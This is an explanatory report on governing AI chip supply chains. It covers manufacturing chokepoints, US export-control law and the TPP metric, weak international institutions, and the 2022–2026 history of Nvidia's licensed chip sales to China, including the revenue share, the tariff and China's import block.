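# Governing AI Chip Supply Chains: Institutions, Experiments and Conflicting Interests

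## How AI chips are made and who can control them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. A well-known example is the H100, which the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. Firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea help make these chips, and at several stages one or two firms do nearly all the work. Such a stage is a chokepoint, because whoever has power over its suppliers can cut off everyone else's supply.

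In October 2022 the United States began using these chokepoints against China on a large scale, with export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. Governments and firms have since tried licences, revenue shares, tariffs, government shareholdings, tracking schemes and international coalitions, and have revised or suspended many of these within a year or two. No treaty or standing institution governs the whole chain. Following a single chip through it helps show why.

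### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factory, so it pays other companies to make it. AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips and pay others to make them, though Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of computing power, finds that these four American companies used more than 90% of two specialised inputs in 2025. One was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. The other was the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor in one unit. AI chips are almost the only use for either input, so outside China the four firms account for nearly all AI chip design.

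Designers need specialised software to place and wire the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H100. Three companies sell most of it: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share at over 85%. For some tasks, a single company dominates. Synopsys has over 90% of the market for the final timing check, and Siemens has over 85% for the check that a layout obeys the factory's rules, of which there can be more than 25,000. Chip manufacturers require particular programs for these last checks. A designer who switches programs must also rerun every later step, and an error that reaches the manufactured chip costs $50–100 million and causes a delay of six to twelve months. A Chinese software company therefore has to persuade manufacturers as well as designers to use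 its programs.

The finished file goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Its factory, or fab, builds the chip up in layers on a silicon wafer and prints the pattern of each layer with light, a step called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and it needs a Dutch licence to export them. Nikon and Canon, in Japan, compete with ASML in machines for coarser patterns. Bean and Kuehn's *Building Resilient Supply Chains* lists the other leading toolmakers as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Their machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers. A fab needs every type of machine, so lacking one type can stop production.

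TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the H100's processor. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's share of the world's foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC, China's largest foundry. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports 72.5% for TSMC in the previous quarter. Both figures include old and simple chips. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90% for the advanced processes that AI chips need.

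The memory comes from elsewhere, mostly South Korea. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix at 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American company Micron at 18%. Their shares can shift quickly (SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier), but no fourth supplier appears in the figures. HBM has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), HBM rose from about half of the four designers' component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, and it remains scarce.

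TSMC packages the processor and memory stacks together by setting them side by side on a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring, a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC essentially controls this packaging capacity too, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes, so a customer that found another foundry for its processor would still need somewhere to package it. The fab makes the processor about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before.

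Server assembly is much less concentrated. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the chips on boards and build them into servers, as do American companies such as Dell and Supermicro. Other firms can enter this business without an EUV machine or a decade of process engineering. Chips also start to become harder to trace through records at this stage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that chip vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips.

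The supply chain ends at data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also finds that Google held the most, largely in chips of its own design, so a chip's designer is sometimes also its final owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, though that estimate leaves out smuggled chips. The estimate also counts ownership rather than use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and a Chinese company can rent it abroad in the same way without importing a chip.

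Some of these stages give more leverage than others. The four big designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output in 2025, because phones and PCs need the same factories. Epoch AI observes that when this capacity runs short, an AI chip designer can outbid a phone maker. HBM and packaging have few other buyers, so a designer that runs short of them must wait for new capacity. A government that wants to limit the number of AI chips without affecting phones would therefore look first at HBM and packaging. This may not last, because the newest AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process that phone makers use and will take up more of its capacity.

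*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could track new AI chips far more easily than they could find chips already in circulation, because only a few plants make them, using equipment from a few suppliers. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, and a scheme for that purpose needs much tighter tracking than an ordinary trade control does. But new chips are easier to track under any control, because a regulator can go to a single company, TSMC, whereas a regulator looking for ten thousand H100s that have been resold twice may not know which country to search first.

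### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Most of this supply chain lies outside the United States, but American officials decide whether a company in Shanghai may buy an H100. Their authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export control regulations.

An exporter first has to establish whether an item falls under American jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists several ways it can. The regulations cover everything inside the United States, and American-made goods wherever they are. They also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the value for most destinations, including China, or more than 10% for a few under the strictest embargoes. For certain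 foreign chipmaking machines bound for China there is no minimum, so a single American chip inside can bring the machine under the regulations, subject to exemptions.

None of that would reliably catch a processor made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule does. It extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools, and the version for AI chips works in steps. Take the H100:

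1. It leaves a plant outside the United States in which a major component, such as an etching machine, is itself the product of listed American technology or software. TSMC's fabs are full of such machines.
2. It appears on the American control list as an AI chip.
3. The seller knows that it is going to a covered destination. As the text stood in August 2026, that meant anywhere in the world.

The H100 meets all three conditions, so American law applies to it in Taiwan and when a server company in Malaysia resells it. The law would apply even if a foreign company had designed the chip. Because American companies lead in etching and inspection machines, the rule gives the United States jurisdiction over nearly every advanced chip. It also depends on foreign companies choosing to obey, which they do largely because they need new American machines and spare parts for the ones they already have.

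Whether an item under US jurisdiction needs an export licence depends on the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of sensitive item a code and sets out the destinations that require a licence. AI chips have the code 3A090. The destinations change often. In February 2025 the list required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country. On 19 November 2026 an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and may change after public comment, set new terms. It restored older requirements for groups of countries that include China, and it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips would be diverted to buyers without a licence, as the American law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company applying for a licence must attach a purchase order and state the combined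 computing power of the shipment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do, not on whether an item is on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required "U.S. persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China. An American engineer servicing a machine in a Chinese fab could need a licence even if no American product crossed a border. The November 2026 rule applies the same kind of control to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

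Foundries also have to help enforce export controls. A foundry cannot always tell what a customer's design is for, and the customer may have reason to lie. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires a foundry to treat an advanced processor as a controlled AI chip unless it has grounds beyond the customer's word to think otherwise. It can rely on a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished unit has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for units without HBM. The H100 has 80 billion, far above these limits. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for foundries whose customers lack approval.

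BIS can do all this quickly. American agencies must normally give the public notice and a chance to comment before they regulate, but the 2018 act exempts BIS's rules, as does a separate exception for military and foreign affairs. The November 2026 rule went on public display on a Monday, and companies had to comply from that Thursday. Companies know that an administration can reverse its own rules just as quickly.

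BIS officers may inspect a buyer abroad before they grant a licence and look for the goods after delivery. The regulations require them to follow the host country's laws as far as possible, and in practice they need that country's cooperation, which makes checking slower.

### Total processing performance

The law also needs a way to say which chips are powerful enough to matter. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as

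TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The formula includes it because a chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. Without it, a maker could raise or lower a chip's score by quoting its speed for a different number format.

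An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so MacTOPS is 495 and TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If number formats give different results, the highest counts. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rule excludes that figure.

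A chip falls in the top tier of control if its TPP is 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's score. If this were the only test, a designer could sell several small chips, each below the limit, for the buyer to wire together. The top tier therefore also includes chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so the top-tier control applies. At 800 square millimetres, its density would be 2.5 and it would fall outside the top tier, but it would use far more silicon for the same work. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19.

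TPP is practical as a legal measure because anyone can calculate it from a datasheet, and the rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its own literature. But TPP measures only arithmetic performance, not how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often matters more for running a finished model. BIS controls HBM sold separately, based on its bandwidth per square millimetre, but that control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. A designer can therefore reduce a chip's arithmetic performance to stay under a limit while keeping its memory fast.

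### Why no international body fills the gap

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 member states that agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Members add to the lists by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block proposals to tighten controls on advanced technology. Russia has itself been a main target of such controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The arrangement would otherwise be an obvious body to coordinate controls on AI chips, since the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all belong.

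Removing Russia would leave the Wassenaar Arrangement with other weaknesses. Its founders deliberately gave it less power than its predecessor, CoCom, the Cold War committee in which Western governments could veto one another's sales to the Soviet bloc. Each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The arrangement names no target country, which makes it awkward to use for controls aimed at China. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips in question, is not a member.

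In principle, trade law limits the export controls that governments can impose. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the core treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally forbids restrictions on exports. But Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each country judges this for itself, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels may examine whether an emergency exists, and in 2022 others rejected American security defences. The 2022 rulings had little effect because the United States appealed them to a body that has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, when American vetoes on new judges left it with too few members.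 China filed a complaint against the chip controls in December 2022, but the United States could block a ruling in China's favour with the same kind of appeal.

Exporting countries have no forum for settling common rules, and no court can effectively strike down any one country's rules. That leaves control to national law and to bargaining among governments and companies with rather different aims.

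### Who wants what

Governments disagree internally as well as with each other. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of its November 2026 rule, committed the United States in a single sentence to spreading American technology around the world and to keeping it from uses that threaten national security. It also attributed the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a regulator announcing its own rule. The table below is a simplification, since views differ within every group.

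| Group | What it wants | Where this causes conflict |
|---|---|---|
| US security officials | To keep powerful chips, and the means of making them, from China's armed forces and AI developers | Companies lose sales, and allies have to enforce rules they did not write |
| US trade officials | Foreign customers who depend on American chips, factories at home, and concessions to trade with Beijing | Security officials may see the same sales as leaks |
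| Chip designers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Access to every large market, including China, and rules that hold still for the year or two a design takes | Their best customers may be the ones Washington worries about most |
| Foundries, such as TSMC and Samsung | Full factories and the trust of all their customers | US rules make them investigate those customers |
| Equipment makers, such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron | Sales and service contracts in China, on the same terms as foreign competitors | Each loses business if its own government moves first |
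| Cloud firms, such as Microsoft and Oracle | Scarce chips, and freedom to build where power is cheap and rent to whoever pays | Renting can give a Chinese company what it may not import |
| Allied governments, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | American protection, healthy exports and a say in the rules | China is a major customer and can retaliate |
| China's government | A chip industry that no foreign government can cut off | Its factories still need foreign machines and memory |
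| Chinese buyers | The best chips available now, with software their engineers know | Beijing may want them to buy Chinese |

The first two rows explain much of the instability in American policy, since one administration contains both groups and the balance between them can shift without an election. The difference between the last two rows gets less attention, but Chinese companies and the Chinese state also have different priorities. A company racing to train a model wants Nvidia chips this quarter, while a planner in Beijing may accept worse chips for several years if the orders build up a domestic supplier.

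There is also a dispute about whether controls serve even the security officials' own aim. Bean and Kuehn set out the doubts around 2024. American companies fund research partly from Chinese revenue, so lost sales can erode the lead that the controls are meant to protect. Foreign firms may also design American parts out of their products to escape American jurisdiction, and China has redoubled its push for self-sufficiency. Market figures since then only partly support these doubts. The Chinese company CXMT's share of the world market for ordinary memory rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026. SMIC's share of foundry revenue stayed at 5% from mid-2025 to the third quarter of 2026, though the market grew so fast that its sales still reached a record. No Chinese producer yet appears in the market-share figures for HBM, where the controls have the greatest effect.

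### Two theories and four questions

Two bodies of political theory offer competing interpretations of this supply chain. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the first "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. They observed that trade networks tend to develop hubs through which most of the traffic passes, whereas economists had expected these networks to spread power because all the participants depend on one another. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

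The chip chain fits this account well, with the foreign direct product rule as the legal authority and TSMC as the hub, but it differs in two respects. First, a country can stockpile chips and machines and keep using them for years, whereas a bank expelled from SWIFT loses service the same day. Second, several governments hold hubs, so coercion invites retaliation in kind. The Netherlands holds one in EUV machines, South Korea in memory, and China in the mining and processing of minerals such as gallium and germanium. China has already restricted exports of these minerals in response to American controls.

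Charles Sabel, a legal scholar, and Jonathan Zeitlin, a political scientist, developed the other theory, "experimentalist governance", largely from their studies of the European Union. They argued that when nobody yet knows how to solve a problem and no authority can solve it alone, governments do best to agree on broad goals and let those closest to the work pursue them in different ways. The participants then report and compare results, and everyone uses what they have learned to revise the rules and, if necessary, the goals.

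Rules count as experimentation in Sabel and Zeitlin's sense only if they are provisional and someone monitors them and revises them on evidence. Chip rules change constantly, and BIS often issues them in interim form, but that alone does not meet the definition. A government that drops a rule because a company lobbied against it, or because a rival cut off its minerals, has learned something about power but possibly nothing about the rule. The transistor limits for foundries are a borderline case because they rise in 2027 and 2029, but on dates that BIS fixed in advance and not in response to results. The addition of five countries in November 2026 fits the definition better, since BIS gave diversion as its reason, but how well it fits depends on how good the evidence of diversion was.

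One can distinguish coercion, experiment and plain bargaining by asking the same four questions about every arrangement, whether it is a licence for Nvidia or an international coalition.

The body that issues a rule may not be the one that decided what it says, as BIS's remark about the Treasury and the National Security Council shows. Sometimes a company decides which customers to supply during a shortage.

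Controls on AI chips may harm a designer that loses a market, an ally whose exporters face retaliation, or a buyer in a third country who waits months for a licence. Those harmed without having had a say are the most likely to look for ways around the controls.

**Who can check compliance?** A foundry can count the transistors on a chip, but it cannot see who rents time on that chip two years later in another country. A government that can find out may have no interest in telling the US government.

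The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can withdraw a rule within days, but other decisions in the chip supply chain are harder to reverse. A fab takes years to build and cannot be moved afterwards. Once a Chinese customer has rewritten its software for Chinese chips, a new American export licence may not bring that customer back.

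## Licensing Nvidia's chips for sale to China

In October 2022 the US government limited which Nvidia chips Chinese companies could buy. It tightened the limit a year later, stopped sales of the last permitted model in April 2025, and allowed them again that summer in exchange for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it made it possible to sell China a chip almost seven times as powerful as that model. Chinese officials then held back most of the imports, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping.

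### Chips built to fit the limits

The October 2022 controls covered a chip if it scored 4,800 or more on the measure now called TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time, the A100, met both criteria. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept their arithmetic speed but had slower links, so Nvidia could sell them to China without a licence. Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

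In October 2023, BIS replaced the link test with a performance density test, which brought the H800 under export controls. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of control began for a chip like this one. Chips with a lower TPP could also fall into that tier if their density was 3.2 or more, but the H20's was about 2.9. No limit applied to packaged memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 a memory speed of 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. This made the H20 good for running models, though it was weak for training them.

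Chinese companies bought many of Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. It would have sold more, but on 9 April the US government told it by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use, and the final charge was $4.5 billion.

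### The 15% share

That ban lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against it, and in mid-July 2025 the company said that US officials had promised it licences. In August it emerged that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of the revenue from the sales in return. President Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. AMD accepted the same terms for its China chip, the MI308.

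The US government never published a regulation requiring the payment, as Nvidia told investors at the end of August. There was also very little revenue to share. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to July 2025 and about $50 million worth in the next quarter, 15 per cent of which would be $7.5 million.

This time Chinese officials obstructed the sales. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television in July that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best chips. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia said the chip had none. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from ordering the H20, and Nvidia asked its suppliers to pause production.

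Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He called the payment a tariff (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

### How much more the H200 can do

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP, about 15,800. The table compares it with the H20, with the ceiling that BIS set in January 2026, and with the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation that China is still not allowed to buy.

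| | H20 | H200 | January 2026 ceiling | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 | below 21,000 | about 36,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | below 6,500 | about 8,000 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 but reads from memory only 1.2 times as fast. The value of the concession therefore depends on how the chips are used. Training is mostly arithmetic, so a company that needs 30 days to train a model on a cluster of H200s would need about 200 days on the same number of H20s, assuming it used both equally well.

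Generating text is different because the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each word or part of a word it produces. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read the model 57 times a second and an H200 69 times, so for a single user the H200 is only about a fifth faster. The gap widens when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic each time it reads the model.

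The ceiling allows chips considerably stronger than the H200. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, and BIS named it alongside the H200 as an example of a chip that could qualify. The limit on memory bandwidth closes a gap in earlier rules that Nvidia had exploited with the H20.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Until then officials had started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence. Under the new policy they judge each application on its merits, though they may still refuse, and the exporter must meet a list of conditions:

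- **Supply.** The chip must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter certifies that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
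- **Testing.** An independent laboratory must check a sample from every shipment against the specifications in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the deal.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Military use remains off limits.

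The volume cap is looser than it looks because its wording appears to count all American shipments of the product so far, and Nvidia had been selling H200s in the United States since 2024. If it had shipped a million H200s there, it could send 500,000 to China even if American buyers had since switched to Blackwell chips.

Some of these conditions are also much easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and Nvidia knows which American orders are late. But BIS cannot directly see who logs in to a data centre in Shanghai, so it has to rely on the buyer's reports and on inspections that the Chinese government would have to permit.

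The rule covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that shipments from any other country still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to be shipped to the United States before they can go to China under the rule. The presumption also remains for Chinese companies' sites outside China. Alibaba would have some chance of getting a licence for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but an application for the same chips in Malaysia would probably fail.

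Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's announcement that permitting sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Three people told the technology news site The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. If they are right, the decisions were less "case by case" than the official procedure implied.

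### Charging for an export

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but in 1998 the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, that such a charge must match the service. The case concerned a harbour fee of 0.125% of a cargo's value. Because a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbour, the court called the fee a tax and struck it down for exports. A charge of 15% of revenue, 120 times the rate of the harbour fee, is open to the same objection.

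The second objection comes from the Export Control Reform Act, the statute that gives BIS its powers. It forbids any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the 15%, but calling it a contract rather than a tax is a weak answer to both objections, because the other party to the contract decides whether the companies may trade. The two companies were also the best placed to sue, but they wanted the licences and so had strong reason not to.

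The government found a legally sounder way to collect its 25% share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports, and section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Trump did so on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS released its rule. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies and some other domestic uses. The tariff therefore falls on chips "not intended for use in the United States", according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The tariff and the licensing rule use the same performance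 thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The two measures work together like this:

1. TSMC makes an H200 in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it into the United States, because BIS will consider a licence only for exports from there, and pays the 25% tariff.
3. A laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its licence. An importer who sends goods abroad again can normally reclaim most of the duty, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

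So in form, the government collects its share without taxing an export or charging for a licence, though a court might still consider what the tariff does in practice. The proclamation justifies the tariff by America's dependence on foreign chips, and none of its reasons mentions China. It is hard to see how a chip that enters the country for a laboratory test and then leaves makes the United States more dependent on imports. However, American courts have usually given presidents wide latitude under section 232.

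### What reached China

Chinese officials were unenthusiastic from the start. Before the rule came out, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In mid-January Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let the chip in, and that officials had warned technology companies against buying it unless they had to.

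The US government had meanwhile approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but almost no chips were shipped for half a year. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia's accounts are consistent with his statement. H200s for customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chinese restrictions prevented Nvidia from selling all the chips its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year.

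In August Chinese officials began to grant import licences one at a time, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice that meant Hong Kong, one of the few places acceptable to both governments. American export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so chips there satisfy the BIS rule, while China's customs service treats it as a separate territory. However, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run so many chips.

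AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November. Their total processing performance (TPP) equals that of four million H20s. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, its best result under the scheme. A 25% tariff on that amount would be $600 million, or less if Nvidia declared a lower value at the border than it charged its customers. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips. Even at $20,000 each, those chips would cost $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales.

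On 17 November Colette Kress, who was briefly running the company, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, after revelations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company under investigation over smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". On the same day the company set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The board reinstated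 Huang on 23 November. In early December the shipments had not resumed, although the US government was still willing to license them.

### Would selling keep China dependent?

Huang makes two arguments for selling to China. The first is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will tend to stay with American technology. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA tools, and adapting those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. The second is that keeping American suppliers out would give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, a protected market in which to grow. Huang argued this in remarks for two House committees on 1 December 2026, in which he also said that the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He has an obvious interest in selling to China, whose AI market he has valued at $50 billion (ABC News, *Jensen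 Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote in July 2026. He and his allies in Congress argue that China has plenty of engineers and electricity but that its AI companies lack computing power most of all, so every chip sold eases their main shortage. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and itself needs a lot of computing power, which is scarce.

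The evidence on software partly supports Huang. DeepSeek stayed with Nvidia even when the best chip it could legally buy had slower links, and the big internet companies took H200s as soon as officials let them. But a company can train its models on Nvidia chips while adapting them to run on Huawei's, and Chinese officials have been pushing companies to do this. Selling chips may slow the switch away from Nvidia's software without preventing it.

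The behaviour of Chinese officials counts both for and against Huang's argument about Huawei. They kept hundreds of thousands of chips from companies that wanted them, apparently to reduce dependence on American technology. This suggests they agree with him that Nvidia's sales would hurt domestic suppliers. But it also means that an American licence cannot take away Huawei's protected market, because the Chinese government can refuse imports.

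Huang could reply that the US government provoked China's turn against the H20. Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of the chips in early 2025, and their government let them. Chinese officials turned seriously against the chip only after the US government had cut off the supply and restored it. That order of events fits his account, and any planner in Beijing would have learned from it that American supply was unreliable. But the American letter that cut off the supply is unlikely to explain the whole change, because Lutnick's remark came in the same weeks, Huawei's chips were improving, and China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips is older than any of these controls. The later offer of the H200, a far better chip, did not reverse the change. Nvidia's best quarter of H200 sales brought in about half as much as the H20 had in its last quarter before the ban.

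There is good evidence for Amodei's claim that computing power is scarce in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 also supports the claim, even allowing for smuggling. Prices are further evidence. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) found that a Chinese university's purchase in October listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, roughly $60,000, and that a quote for a server with eight of the chips had about tripled in a year. But a quote is only an asking price, and the worldwide memory shortage and the Chinese government's own import block were also pushing prices up.

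That block is awkward for Amodei's side, because if chips were China's most urgent need, its government would probably have let in 600,000 of them. Most likely, planners prioritized building up Huawei, despite its limited output, over what the companies need now. Computing power can be the scarcest input for China's AI companies even if it is not the government's first concern.

American policy on the H200 has mattered less since January 2026 than either man suggests, because the Chinese government has set the tighter limit. But if Chinese buyers already own the chips in Hong Kong, Chinese officials could release them within days, and the US government would have no practical way to get them back. Amodei's argument is stronger for Blackwell chips, because each would add more than twice the computing power of an H200 and nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it would reject them.

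### Bills in Congress

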